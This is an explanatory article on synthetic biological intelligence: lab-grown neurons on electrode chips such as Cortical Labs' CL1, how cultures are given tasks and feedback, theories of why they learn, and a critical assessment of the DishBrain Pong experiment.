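# Synthetic biological intelligence: what it can do, why it is hard to forecast, and its moral status

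## What is synthetic biological intelligence?

Synthetic biological intelligence (SBI) connects living, lab-grown neural tissue to electronics and software so that the tissue takes part in a task, such as moving the paddle in a video game or telling one electrical signal from another. Some neuroscientists and engineers who work on SBI want a better way to study how brain tissue processes information and how diseases and drugs affect it. Others hope to build computers that need less energy and training data than silicon machines. Companies now rent out these systems over the internet, and laboratories have been able to buy them since 2025.

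### A CL1 on the bench

The system on sale is the CL1, a shoebox-sized unit in which about 800,000 living human neurons grow across a chip. The Melbourne company Cortical Labs released it on 2 March 2025, according to Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) describes the chip as an 8-square-millimetre grid of 64 electrodes, 60 of them open to the user. *Neural interface*, a documentation page for software that links a video game to the CL1, puts the number of usable electrodes at 59, because the hardware reserves five. Sources also differ on the number of neurons. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), a survey from Dresden University of Technology by Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, puts it at 8 million, but other accounts agree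 on 800,000, so the larger figure is probably an error.

Neurons outside a body die unless something replaces the functions of blood. In the CL1, pumps circulate a nutrient liquid, a filter removes waste, and the unit keeps the temperature and gas mix steady. The cells survive for up to six months, according to *Introducing the CL1* by Cortical Labs, the unit's maker. A rack of 30 units draws 850 to 1,000 watts, or roughly 30 watts per unit, according to Lab Online's *Biological computer could revolutionise medical sciences*. The same article says the units are meant for laboratories that can grow their own cells. Others can rent access remotely. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* lists a purchase price of $35,000 and a remote rental price of $300 a week.

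*CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Cortical Labs staff, describes how a user interacts with the cells through a program in Python, a common programming language. The program chooses electrodes and sets the strength and length of each electrical pulse. In one example, the pulse is 2 microamps in one direction for 200 microseconds, then the same in the other direction. The program receives a list of spikes, the brief electrical signals neurons use to communicate, with the time of each spike and the number of the electrode that detected it. It can check for new spikes and respond with new pulses up to 25,000 times a second.

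The customer's code runs on ordinary electronics inside the unit, and only electrical current reaches the neurons. The company's advertising is therefore imprecise when it invites customers to deploy code "directly to the real neurons". The program also does not control how the neurons respond to the current. Hogan and colleagues guarantee the order and timing of the pulses, but they explicitly do not guarantee that the cells will respond in the same way twice.

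### From a skin cell to a spike

A neuron takes in signals through its branches and sends them on through one long fibre. When the incoming signals push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, and the voltage jumps and falls back within about a millisecond. This jump, called a spike, runs down the fibre to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to spike.

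The "neurons" of artificial neural networks, which add up weighted inputs and apply a threshold, only roughly resemble biological ones. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which researchers needed an artificial network with five to eight internal layers to imitate a single pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex (the brain's outer sheet).

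Connections between neurons also change with use, which is called plasticity. In one well-studied form, a synapse tends to strengthen if the sending cell spikes a few milliseconds before the receiving cell, and to weaken if the order is reversed. Stimulating a culture (living neurons in a dish or on a chip) therefore gives the cells an input and may also change how they respond to the next one, which is why researchers hope cultures can be taught.

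For decades the neurons came from rodents, usually embryos, so growing more cultures meant killing more animals. Another source became possible in 2006, when biologists found that they could turn ordinary adult cells back into stem cells, which multiply in the laboratory and can become almost any tissue. The CL1's neurons are made this way from the skin or blood cells of adult donors.

*Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of turning stem cells into neurons. The slow method adds a series of chemicals, timed to imitate embryonic development, and produces a mixture of neurons and supporting cells. The fast method switches on one or two master genes and produces almost pure neurons of a chosen type, but a pure population may lack activity that arises only when several cell types interact. Nobody yet knows which mixture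 a given task requires. Kagan and colleagues call the smallest sufficient mixture a "minimal viable brain" and expect that several different ones will work for any given set of functions.

The electrode array connects the tissue to the machine. It is a plate with a grid of tiny electrodes. Gizmodo's *This $35,000 Computer Is Powered by Trapped Human Brain Cells* quotes Brett Kagan, Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer, describing it as "basically just metal and glass". When a nearby cell spikes, the voltage at an electrode changes slightly, and the electronics record the change. The same electrode can also deliver current to trigger spikes. The CL1 has 59 usable electrodes under 800,000 cells, or one for about 13,500 neurons, so it samples the culture's activity rather than tracking every cell. What an electrode picks up also depends on how far away the cells are and how mature they are.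 Other laboratories use high-density arrays, which have far more electrodes and record activity in finer detail.

### Flat cultures and brain organoids

Most SBI experiments use flat cultures, in which the cells settle on a coated surface in roughly a single layer. Every cell is close to the nutrient liquid, and many lie near an electrode. *Starting a Synthetic Biological Intelligence Lab from Scratch* (Tanveer, Patel and colleagues, 2024) recommends flat cultures to beginners because they are the simplest to grow.

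Researchers grow brain organoids from the same stem cells, but in wells the cells cannot stick to. The cells stick to one another instead and organise themselves into a small ball, following part of the process by which an embryo's brain develops. Depending on the method, the result resembles developing cortex, hippocampus or midbrain, and researchers can fuse several organoids into an "assembloid". Each cell has more neighbours to connect with than it would in a flat layer.

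Organoids are hard to supply with nutrients because they normally have no blood vessels. Tanveer and colleagues estimate that nutrients can soak about 300 micrometres into the tissue, so an organoid more than about 0.6 millimetres across begins to die at the core. A flat electrode array also touches only the underside of an organoid, so several groups are developing three-dimensional arrays.

An organoid can have far fewer neurons than a monolayer. A single organoid at the Swiss company FinalSpark contains around 10,000, a small fraction of the number on one CL1 chip. Both categories are also broad, because monolayers can have engineered patterns and organoids differ widely in size and cell types. The biologists and ethicists who proposed the usual definition of SBI see the two as part of a continuum, and they object to people raising ethical concerns about anything called an organoid while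 ignoring anything called a monolayer.

### What counts as SBI

That definition comes from *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes an SBI system as one made by deliberately combining biological and silicon parts in vitro, meaning outside a living body, "for the purpose of goal-directed or otherwise intelligent behavior". Four borderline cases show what the definition includes and excludes.

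Brain implants are not SBI, even though they combine electrodes with living neurons, often for a specific purpose such as moving a cursor. The 2023 paper explicitly excludes brain-computer interfaces because they involve whole organisms. Brain-inspired chips such as Intel's Loihi are not SBI either, because they contain nothing living, although their circuits exchange spikes much as neurons do.

An organoid in a drug test is harder to classify. Usually a researcher adds a compound and measures whether the cells survive and how often they fire. This is ordinary cell biology, because nobody is trying to get behaviour out of the tissue. But if the researcher connects the same organoid to a simple game and measures whether the drug changes how it plays, it becomes SBI. Kagan and colleagues recommend this kind of test, arguing that the function of neural tissue is to process information and that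 a drug screen should measure that function. Whether an organoid counts as SBI therefore depends on what people do with it, and can change from one experiment to the next.

A human organoid transplanted into a rat's brain can receive a blood supply and connect with the rat's neurons, which no organoid in a dish can do. The transplanted organoid may well be more capable, but it does not count as SBI because it is inside an animal. "SBI" refers to an engineering arrangement, so we cannot infer from the label what something's neurons can do or how people ought to treat it.

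Schottlender and colleagues found several conflicting definitions of SBI in use. They count a system as SBI only if it runs in a closed loop, meaning that the tissue's activity must change the task and the changed task must determine the next stimulation. The 2023 definition has no such condition. An organoid that only transforms a signal for a computer to interpret could therefore count as SBI under the 2023 definition, but it does not under the newer one.

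### A disputed name

The word "intelligence" is misleading here, and Kagan and colleagues put it in quotation marks when they describe what neurons showed in a simulated game. A culture that moves a paddle towards a ball somewhat more often than chance would meet their definition, while most readers will take the word to mean something closer to reasoning or understanding. The definition is also circular, since it includes the phrase "otherwise intelligent".

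Marketing widens the gap. On its home page, Cortical Labs uses the slogan "Artificial Actual Intelligence" and claims that its neurons "taught themselves" to play Pong. The page also links to a letter and a survey on nomenclature, so the company evidently considers the terminology unsettled. Critics had already objected to the word "sentience" in its scientists' 2022 paper on Pong. Kagan has since proposed "bioengineered intelligence" for systems whose makers control the tissue's structure more tightly.

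Organoid intelligence is the branch that works with organoids. Tanveer and colleagues treat it as a subset of SBI. The Dresden survey distinguishes the two more sharply, since much organoid work studies how the tissue develops rather than any task, and it counts organoids as SBI only when they are in a closed loop. A 2025 editorial, *Intersection between the biological and digital*, also calls organoid intelligence a subset but defines SBI as the use of artificial intelligence to enhance biological systems, which need not involve neurons.

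"Wetware" is laboratory slang for the living part, which sits in liquid. Wetware computing is the broader category of using any living material to process information, including reactions inside single cells. Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons* also describes researchers who compute with bacteria and networks of fungal threads.

### From chick neurons to a commercial product

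Biologists could keep neurons alive outside the body by 1910, but they had no good way to exchange signals with a whole network of them until the first electrode arrays in the 1970s. Schottlender and colleagues date the first culture of separated neurons to 1974, when researchers took 400 cells from a chick embryo and measured their response to chemicals and electric current.

Researchers moved from recording neurons to controlling devices with them in 2000, when a team connected neurons from a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a mobile robot. Soon afterwards, Thomas DeMarse, Steve Potter and colleagues used cultured rat neurons to steer a simulated animal, the "Animat", and DeMarse later tried the same with a flight simulator. In an art project named MEART, spikes from rat neurons moved pens across paper, and a camera filming the drawing supplied the feedback. Most projects over the next two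 decades used robots. Kagan and colleagues judge that the early attempts at goal-directed behaviour were not robust or detailed enough to establish that the neurons learned, and that some never went through full peer review.

Stem cells then gave researchers a new source of neurons. Researchers developed human brain organoids in 2013, and by the end of that decade laboratories could routinely grow human neurons. In 2022 Cortical Labs and its academic partners published the experiment that made the field famous. Their system, DishBrain, used human and mouse neurons on an array to play a simplified version of Pong. Cortical Labs followed it in 2025 with the CL1, which it bills as the world's first "code deployable biological computer", though Schottlender and colleagues mention an older commercial platform, NeuroRighter, that other teams had already used to let cultures control robots.

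### Who builds what

Cortical Labs builds the CL1 and runs racks of them for remote users. It also contributes to much of the field's literature. Kagan of Cortical Labs is an author of the 2023 definition, the 2025 review of methods and the tutorial for new laboratories, so fewer accounts of the basics come from people with no stake in the product than a reader might expect from the number of papers.

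FinalSpark rents out organoids through its Neuroplatform. Each unit holds four organoids, which are half a millimetre wide and have eight electrodes each. The platform can expose them to dopamine, a chemical that brains use in signalling reward. Scientific American reported that the organoids live about 100 days on average and that rent was $500 a month. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* later reported a monthly rent of $1,000. Benjamin Ward-Cherrier, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, uses the platform to link organoids to a robot, so that the tissue's response selects a movement. In Communications of the ACM's *Could Biocomputers Revolutionize Scientific Research*, he said he would like more electrodes, partly to pick out the most informative spots.

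The university groups mostly grow their own tissue. Lena Smirnova's laboratory at Johns Hopkins, where the organoid intelligence programme took shape, studies how organoids develop and how to make them suitable for computing. At UC Santa Cruz, the Braingeneers team gives cortical organoids feedback and studies whether they learn from it. The University of Illinois leads Mind in Vitro, a seven-year project with $15 million from the US National Science Foundation, which develops reproducible sheets of neurons and the equipment to stimulate them. A group at Indiana University instead uses reservoir computing, which doesn't involve training the tissue. In its system, Brainoware, an organoid on a high-density array transforms an incoming signal, such as a recording of speech, and only simple software learns to read the result.

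## How is a culture of neurons given a task and made to learn?

A culture on an electrode array can receive electrical pulses and sometimes chemicals, and its only output is spikes. To give it a task, researchers write software that turns an image or the state of a game into pulses, and turns the spikes that follow into an answer or a move. To teach it, they add stimulation that depends on how well the culture did. Researchers broadly agree on how to build this feedback loop but disagree about why the feedback should teach the tissue anything.

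### One turn of the loop

*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, describes a complete loop built on the CL1. A simulated agent on a six-by-six grid looks for food by following an odour. At each step it can move forward, turn left or turn right.

The simulation measures the odour and reduces it to one number: -1 if the smell is strongest to the agent's left, 0 if it is strongest straight ahead, and +1 if it is strongest to the right or behind. Software encodes that number as a pulse frequency. The CL1 stimulates a group of electrodes in the centre of the chip at that frequency, for two or four seconds in the settings that worked best. Meanwhile, it records spikes in three other regions of the chip, one for each possible move. Software decodes the spikes into a move by comparing the three regions,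 and the agent makes that move.

The simulation then scores the move. Finding the food earns 2 points and hitting a wall loses 0.2 points. For any other move, the score is the change in odour strength. A positive score triggers one kind of feedback stimulation, and a zero or negative score triggers another. The feedback lasts twice as long as the stimulation that carried the odour reading, so a full turn takes about 6 or 12 seconds. The software then takes a new odour reading, which depends on where the culture's spikes sent the agent.

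Zhou and colleagues write the path from reading to move as three functions, one inside another:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the odour reading, which the encoder, e, turns into a grid of zeros and ones. The grid has a row for each electrode and a column for each instant, and a one means "deliver a pulse". The biological map, b, is whatever the tissue does to turn those pulses into voltages at the electrodes. A spike detector reduces the voltages to another grid of zeros and ones, which the decoder, d, turns into the move, y.

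Each function has settings. The team fixes the settings of e and d before a trial and leaves them alone. The settings of b, written θ, change from one step to the next:

θ(next) = g(r(score), θ(now))

In this equation, r is the feedback stimulation that the score selects, and g is how the tissue changes in response. θ stands for the strength of every synapse, the excitability of every cell and much else. Nobody can measure θ in a culture or write out b or g.

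The notation shows where an improvement must come from. If the encoder and decoder stay the same and the agent gets better at finding food, the tissue must have changed. The chip's layout does not favour the correct move, because the central electrodes all deliver the same pulses and the three recording regions are equally far from them.

However, cultures also change spontaneously, which the team's equations allow for, so a change in b is not necessarily learning. The team uses the word "learning" only for changes that improve the score. The decoder is slightly less fixed than the notation implies, because it compares spike counts with a baseline that the software measures again before each episode of the game.

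### From a number to pulses, and from spikes to a move

The encoder in this experiment uses rate encoding, in which a larger number becomes a higher pulse frequency. The experimenters choose a minimum and a maximum frequency, and the software places each reading proportionally between them:

F(x) = F_min + (F_max - F_min) × (x - x_min) / (x_max - x_min)

With a minimum of 4 Hz (pulses per second) and a maximum of 60 Hz, the three possible readings become:

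- x = -1: 4 + 56 × 0/2 = 4 Hz
- x = 0: 4 + 56 × 1/2 = 32 Hz
- x = +1: 4 + 56 × 2/2 = 60 Hz

Over two seconds, each central electrode therefore delivers 8, 64 or 120 pulses. An untrained culture does not associate 32 Hz with "straight ahead". A culture that fired more when it received more pulses would not solve the task, because its spike counts would rise in all three regions together. To succeed, the culture has to respond to each frequency in a different region.

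The decoder counts the spikes in each region and divides the count by that region's usual count. Suppose the left, forward and right regions usually produce 10, 20 and 40 spikes in a step, and this time they produce 18, 30 and 44. The ratios are 1.8, 1.5 and 1.1, so the agent turns left, even though the left region produced the fewest spikes. Without this correction, the agent would nearly always follow the region with the most cells near its electrodes.

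DishBrain, the system that played Pong, used a richer code. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, assigned eight electrodes to the ball. The active electrode indicated the ball's height, and a pulse rate between 4 and 40 Hz added information about its position. In an early pilot, the team varied only which electrode was active and kept the rate at 4 Hz, and the cultures did worse.

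### Why should feedback teach the tissue anything?

In machine learning, a reward is a number that an algorithm adjusts itself to increase. A culture has no such algorithm, and an electrical pulse is not inherently good or bad for it. Patel and colleagues note that this makes it hard to train cultured cells with reinforcement learning, the standard method of training by reward. DishBrain's designers turned to the free energy principle for another reason to expect feedback to work.

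This principle is associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the DishBrain paper. It proposes that any self-organising system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings will tend to minimise a quantity called variational free energy. Patel and colleagues give it as:

F = D[q(s), p(s|o)] - log p(o)

In this formula, o is the input the system receives and s is the hidden state of the world that caused it. The system's internal model gives that input a probability, p(o), and -log p(o) is called surprise. With natural logarithms, an input with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of about 4.6. The first term, D, measures the gap between the system's current estimate of the hidden state, q(s), and the best estimate given the input. Since D is never negative, free energy is never lower than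 surprise.

A system can lower this quantity by improving its estimate, which shrinks D, or by acting so that more probable inputs arrive. Friston calls the second method active inference. Words such as "belief" and "surprise" are technical terms here and do not imply that a culture thinks. Active inference suggests a way to teach a culture. If experimenters follow every failure with unpredictable stimulation, the activity that leads to failure should become rarer.

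DishBrain's feedback worked this way. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes pulsed together at 100 Hz for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received unpredictable stimulation at 5 Hz for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Zhou and colleagues adapted the method so that success triggers five orderly bursts at 100 Hz, each 80 milliseconds long. After a failure, each electrode has a one-in-three chance of delivering pulses, and the gaps between pulses vary randomly. Some papers call these signals reward and punishment, but the labels only indicate whether the pulses follow success or failure.

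The rival explanation is that synapses change with activity anyway, and certain patterns of stimulation may simply push them in a useful direction. This would not require an internal model or a tendency to avoid surprise. Kagan and colleagues offer a version of this explanation themselves, in which rapid, orderly bursts may stabilise the connections active during a success, while random pulses may disturb those active during a failure.

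Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017), in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, worked out a more specific version using simulated neurons. It relies on the timing rule for synapses, in which the order of two cells' spikes decides whether their connection strengthens or weakens. *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents* gives the window as 20 milliseconds. If an electrode is stimulating cell A, which connects to cell B, and B's firing stops the stimulation, then A's last spike comes before B's and the connection strengthens. If B's firing instead starts the stimulation, A fires after B and the connection weakens. The network comes to repeat whatever ends stimulation and drop whatever starts it, although no cell has a goal.

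Sinapayen and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three simulated neurons, then with about a hundred, and used it to teach a simulated robot to avoid walls. Their model also reproduced results like those of Shahaf and Marom, who in the early 2000s taught living cultures by switching off the stimulation once the desired response appeared. The simulation shows that the timing rule is sufficient for this kind of learning, but living cultures may learn in another way.

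### What would tell the explanations apart?

In one experiment, the DishBrain team compared three conditions over 486 sessions. Some cultures received the usual feedback. For others, a miss was followed by silence lasting as long as the usual feedback, and then the ball restarted. The rest received no feedback, and when they missed, the ball bounced and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly during a session, but those that received silence still outperformed those with no feedback.

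Stimulation avoidance does not easily explain the result for silence. If cultures repeat whatever stops stimulation, they should learn to miss when a miss is followed by silence. Kagan and colleagues prefer an explanation based on free energy, since a ball that restarts in a random direction is unpredictable even if nothing else happens.

Their measurements only partly fit that explanation. They used the entropy (disorder) of the culture's activity as a stand-in for surprise. As they predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after random feedback. But it rose even higher after silence, even though the cultures learned less from it. The researchers call the results supportive but not conclusive.

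Another problem is that the signals differ in more than predictability. The pulses after a hit come twenty times as fast as those after a miss, and they stop after a tenth of a second rather than four seconds. A culture might respond to any of these differences. The Dresden group's *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* has the same weakness because it uses the same two frequencies and durations. It calls the slow signal "unpredictable" because 5 Hz is far below the rate at which neurons typically fire.

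A better test would hold the number of pulses, their strength and the electrodes constant, and vary only whether the sequence can be predicted. For example, experimenters could give one set of cultures a new irregular sequence after every failure, and another set the same irregular sequence each time. If cultures learn because the pulses are unpredictable, the repeated sequence should lose its effect as it becomes familiar, whereas if they learn because the pulses disturb synapses, the repeated sequence should keep working.

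Kagan and colleagues suggest two further experiments. The first is to deliver stimulation unrelated to the culture's activity, which would test whether the link between action and consequence matters. Both explanations predict that it does, so the second experiment, lengthening the delay between the culture's activity and its effect on the game, should be more informative. The timing rule operates over tens of milliseconds, but in the grid task seconds can pass between the spikes that decide a move and the feedback on it. If cultures still learn across such gaps, some slower process must be supplementing the timing rule.

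The two explanations may be compatible. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* reports that cultures learned to separate two hidden signals mixed in their input. The study attributes this to a modified form of Hebbian plasticity, the strengthening of connections between cells that fire together, and also calls the results "entirely consistent" with the free energy principle. On this view, plasticity is how the tissue minimises free energy.

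A later study, *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tested more detailed predictions in rat neurons, including the effect of drugs, using 32 stimulating electrodes and two hidden sources. But the cultures in these studies received signals without being able to influence what came next, so the studies test the part of the theory about perception. Teaching a culture to play a game depends on the part about action.

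A theory that fits so many mechanisms is also hard to refute. Patel and colleagues, who include Kagan and another Cortical Labs scientist, concede that active inference can make it difficult to establish which biological mechanism produced the learning. Engineers can use the free energy principle to design feedback, and this sometimes works, but that is weak evidence for the theory because ordinary plasticity could produce the same result.

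### Teaching the software instead of the tissue

Reservoir computing avoids the problem by not asking the tissue to learn. Researchers send in a signal, record the response as a list of spike counts, r, and fit a simple formula to it:

y = W r + c

The weights W and the constant c are numbers stored in a computer. Software sets them by standard linear regression, minimising the total squared error on examples with known answers, and the tissue receives no feedback.

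This can work because the tissue does more than relay its input. Suppose the task is to detect when exactly one of two electrodes, A and B, is active. No weighted sum of A and B can do this. If the sum is 0 when both are inactive and 1 when either is active alone, it is 2 when both are active, but the correct answer is 0. If some neurons fire only when both electrodes are active, the readout can use A + B - 2 × (both), which is correct in all four cases. Neurons have thresholds and connect to one another in complicated ways, so a culture produces many such combinations without training. Its activity also takes time to fade, so its response to one input depends partly on earlier ones, which helps with speech and other signals that unfold over time.

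The method still requires the tissue to respond similarly each time it receives the same input and differently to different inputs. Plasticity complicates this because the input can alter the synapses. Patel and colleagues point out that such changes may improve performance but can also make the fitted weights out of date.

### Chemical reward and chosen stimulation

Other groups do want the tissue to learn but doubt that fixed electrical feedback is the best way to teach it. One option is to release dopamine, the brain's own reward signal, after a correct response. This is closer to a true reward than a burst of pulses, if the tissue has cells that respond to dopamine. But Schottlender and colleagues observe that chemicals mostly act slowly and change the general state of the tissue, such as how excitable it is and how strongly its synapses transmit. A dose that spreads and lingers is a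 poor way to indicate which of several recent responses was correct.

Another option is to let software choose the training stimulation. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* explains that this might be necessary because any stimulation can strengthen some synapses and weaken others, and in a tangled network the overall effect is close to random. A pattern that helps one culture may harm another, or may harm the same culture a day later, so the software has to keep checking how the tissue responds and correct for the changes.

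The Braingeneers team does this with organoids. Its software tries different training patterns, tracks which ones preceded better performance, and uses those more often. Reinforcement learning is easy to apply here because the learner that receives the reward is a computer program. The *Overview* also describes a robot experiment by Li and colleagues in which the input pulses never changed. The robot's sensor readings controlled a second stimulus, which altered the synapses and therefore the response to the constant input. In both designs the tissue changes, but any improvement is partly due to the software that controls how it changes.

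### Why encoding is harder than decoding

A researcher who has recorded a culture's spikes can try a thousand decoders on the same recording and keep the best. Testing each encoder, however, takes new time on living tissue and may change the tissue, so the next encoder may be tested on a slightly different culture. Engineers also cannot use the usual method for training artificial networks, which calculates how a small change at the input would affect the error at the output, because that calculation requires a formula for b.

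The tissue is also noisy. The sources of noise that Schottlender and colleagues list include random opening and closing of channels in cell membranes, variation in the release of chemicals at synapses, spontaneous bursts of activity across the culture, and electrical noise in the electrodes. The channel noise matters most when a cell is already close to its firing threshold. The same pulse can therefore trigger a spike one time and not the next.

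In 2026, the Dresden group compared four encodings on a single CL1 culture that had to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, a task on which guessing would score about 50%. The researchers shrank each image to 16 pixels, one for each of 16 electrodes, and each pixel's brightness controlled the pulses at its electrode. They first fitted a decoder to the culture's responses without giving it feedback. They then froze the decoder and gave the culture feedback on each answer, in sessions of 1,000 images that lasted about three hours.

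| Encoding | What carries the brightness | Sessions | Best accuracy without feedback | Best accuracy with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | Gaps between pulses in a short train | 55 | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| Rate, decoded from the earliest spikes | Pulse frequency | 7 | 67.2% | 62.8% |
| Rate, decoded from spike counts | Pulse frequency | 3 | 85.9% | 62.1% |
| Phase | Position of the pulse in a repeating cycle | 2 | 72.7% | 52.5% |
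| Time to first spike | Delay before the pulse | 1 | 67.8% | 51.0% |

Burst encoding scored much higher than time-to-first-spike encoding, but the comparison is uneven. The figures are for each method's best session, and burst encoding had 55 sessions while time-to-first-spike encoding had one. The study presents its results as evidence about one culture only. With four digits instead of two, accuracy with feedback fell to 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

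The last two columns are more informative than the ranking because they show that every method except burst encoding did worse once feedback began. Either the feedback disrupted responses that the decoder could previously tell apart, or the tissue drifted from the state it was in when the researchers fitted the decoder. An encoding therefore has to produce responses that stay distinct during feedback.

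The choice of electrodes also affected the scores. With burst encoding, the best result came from using four electrodes for each feedback signal, and using 16 for each signal lowered the best score to 87.6%. When the set included electrodes whose responses drifted, the best score was 83.3%.

Zhou and colleagues searched more systematically, though only within rate encoding. They chose three or four values for each of six settings, including the minimum and maximum frequency and the strength and width of the pulses, and tested the resulting 1,296 combinations on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours. Twelve combinations produced consistent learning. The maximum frequency made the most difference, and moderate values of 40 to 60 Hz generally worked best. All twelve used the strongest current they tried, 2.5 microamps, so the best value may lie outside the range they searched. They also had to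 rearrange the chip partway through. The first layout, with input and output on opposite sides, worked poorly because the neurons covered the chip unevenly.

Rate encoding thus did badly in the Dresden experiment but well enough in the grid task for cultures to learn. One task sends a single number to a whole group of electrodes, while the other sends 16 numbers to 16 electrodes, and the feedback and cultures also differ. There is therefore no basis yet for calling any encoding the best in general. An encoding that works well at first may also become less effective over time. In later sessions of the Dresden experiment, activity became concentrated in one part of the chip, and accuracy fell despite the team's attempts to compensate.

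## What have living neurons been shown to do?

Neurons in a dish can turn electrical pulses into patterns of spikes that software can use to tell sounds, images or textures apart. In a few experiments, the tissue also got better at a task within a session. There is much less evidence that tissue keeps what it learned from one session to the next. The most famous result, DishBrain's game of Pong, showed only a small improvement within a session.

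### How DishBrain played Pong

Kagan told the US broadcaster NPR, in an interview republished by Michigan Public (2022), that he wanted to know whether cells that receive feedback on the outcome of their actions would "actually be able to change in some sort of goal-directed way". His team tested two kinds of flat culture. One had about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos on each array, and the other had about a million human neurons grown from stem cells. The mouse cultures began firing in synchronised bursts after two weeks, and the human cultures after about ten.

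In each 20-minute session, a culture received the ball's position as pulses. Software counted the spikes in two pairs of regions on the array and moved the paddle up if one pair had more spikes, or down if the other did. Kagan and colleagues used the same layout for every culture, so each culture had to adapt its activity to regions chosen without regard to how its cells had grown.

The main measure was average rally length, the number of hits before a miss. The researchers also counted aces, in which the paddle missed the first ball, and long rallies, in which it hit several balls in a row. The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the last 15.

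A paddle can hit the ball by luck, so the result depends on the controls. The team used three main ones:

- Arrays with nutrient liquid but no cells, where only electrical noise could move the paddle (80 sessions).
- Living cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball (42 sessions).
- A computer simulation in which random numbers moved the paddle (38 sessions).

The comparison used 101 sessions from nine mouse cultures and 138 sessions from 11 human cultures. Rally length increased significantly only in the cultures that played the full game. In the last 15 minutes, both mouse and human cultures outperformed all three controls. In a separate test, kidney cells, which do not spike, showed no improvement.

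The other two measures were less consistent. In the last 15 minutes, the mouse cultures did not have significantly fewer aces than the arrays without cells. The human cultures had significantly more long rallies than the simulation, but not significantly more than the other two controls.

The human cultures also had significantly shorter rallies in the first 5 minutes than the mouse cultures, the empty arrays and the simulation. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells controlled the paddle poorly at first or were perhaps exploring. In either case, some of the human cultures' improvement only brought them up to the level of a random paddle, so their final lead over the controls is better evidence of learning than how much they improved.

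By the end, the human cultures were slightly ahead of the mouse cultures, and the paper offers this as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better. But the human cultures also had more cells and were much older when they played (about 80 days, compared with about 10), so the experiment cannot separate the effect of species from those of age and cell number.

### Did the cultures really learn?

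There is evidence against two less interesting explanations for a rise in score. The first is that stimulation made the cells more active, so the paddle moved more and hit more balls. But the cultures' overall firing stayed steady throughout the game, and the simulated paddle moved more than any other yet played no better than the other controls. The second is that a culture left the paddle in one corner, where it would return some balls repeatedly and miss all the others. The team considers this unlikely because sessions with more long rallies tended to have fewer aces.

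The recordings also suggest that activity reorganised during play. At first, the regions that moved the paddle up and down tended to fire together, which is useless for steering. This correlation fell over about the first five minutes and then levelled off. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) examined 285 game sessions and 147 rest sessions from the same system, measuring how closely activity matched between each pair of 30 representative recording channels. Correlations were stronger in the last two minutes of play than in the first two, but did not change significantly at rest. This does not prove that synapses changed, since two groups of cells can also fire together because they receive the same input.

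When cultures were given the usual feedback, silence or no feedback, only those with the usual feedback improved significantly. But the groups did not differ on every measure, and Kagan and colleagues call some of their conclusions tentative because the controls received different patterns of stimulation.

The 239 game sessions came from only 20 cultures, which weakens the statistics. Sessions with the same culture are not independent, because a culture with unusually well-placed cells may do well every time. The paper's very small p-values appear to have been calculated as if they were, which would make the evidence look stronger than 20 cultures can support. Cell placement clearly did matter, since cultures with lopsided activity played worse, and beyond a certain degree of asymmetry none played better than the controls.

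### How large was the improvement?

The blog post Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* converts the paper's statistics into approximate scores:

| Measure | Before learning or by chance | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hits per rally | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Aces | 50% to 55% of rallies | 48% to 50% |
| Long rallies | 4% to 10% of rallies | 10% to 12% |

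A simple model turns the first row into the chance of hitting any one ball. If that chance is always p, the average number of hits per rally is:

hits per rally = p / (1 - p)

The cultures' average rose from 0.8 hits to 1.05, which means they went from hitting about 44 balls in every 100 to about 51.

Khajehnejad and colleagues report that a culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, or about 52 in the last 15 minutes. Learning added 0.25 hits per rally, or about 13 hits over those 15 minutes.

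The game was also much easier than the arcade version. The electrodes indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, so a player could do well just by moving the paddle up when the ball was above it and down when the ball was below. Cognitive Wonderland points out that a computer program with a single conditional statement could do this and would probably never miss. The post also criticises the promotional videos for showing long rallies, which seldom happened.

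The experiment tested whether feedback could change a culture's behavior, and a small, reliable effect is enough to show that it can. But the effect gives no reason to think that the cultures were good at Pong or close to being useful as computers.

### Criticism and reply

Most critics accepted that the cultures had changed but objected to how the paper described the change. *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022), a blog post from the week of publication, says the networks did "better than chance, but otherwise not very well". It calls the game a metaphor, because software could have displayed the same stimulation and spikes as any of hundreds of other tasks. In a comment the Science Media Centre supplied to journalists, one scientist called the work "super cool" but unsurprising, since networks in the brain learn in the same way. The scientist described the results as simple circuit responses.

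In Scientific American, Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at Japan's RIKEN Center for Brain Science, called the work an important step towards tests of how new drugs affect neurons. Such a test could use a culture that plays poorly, as long as its score changes reliably when a drug changes how the neurons work.

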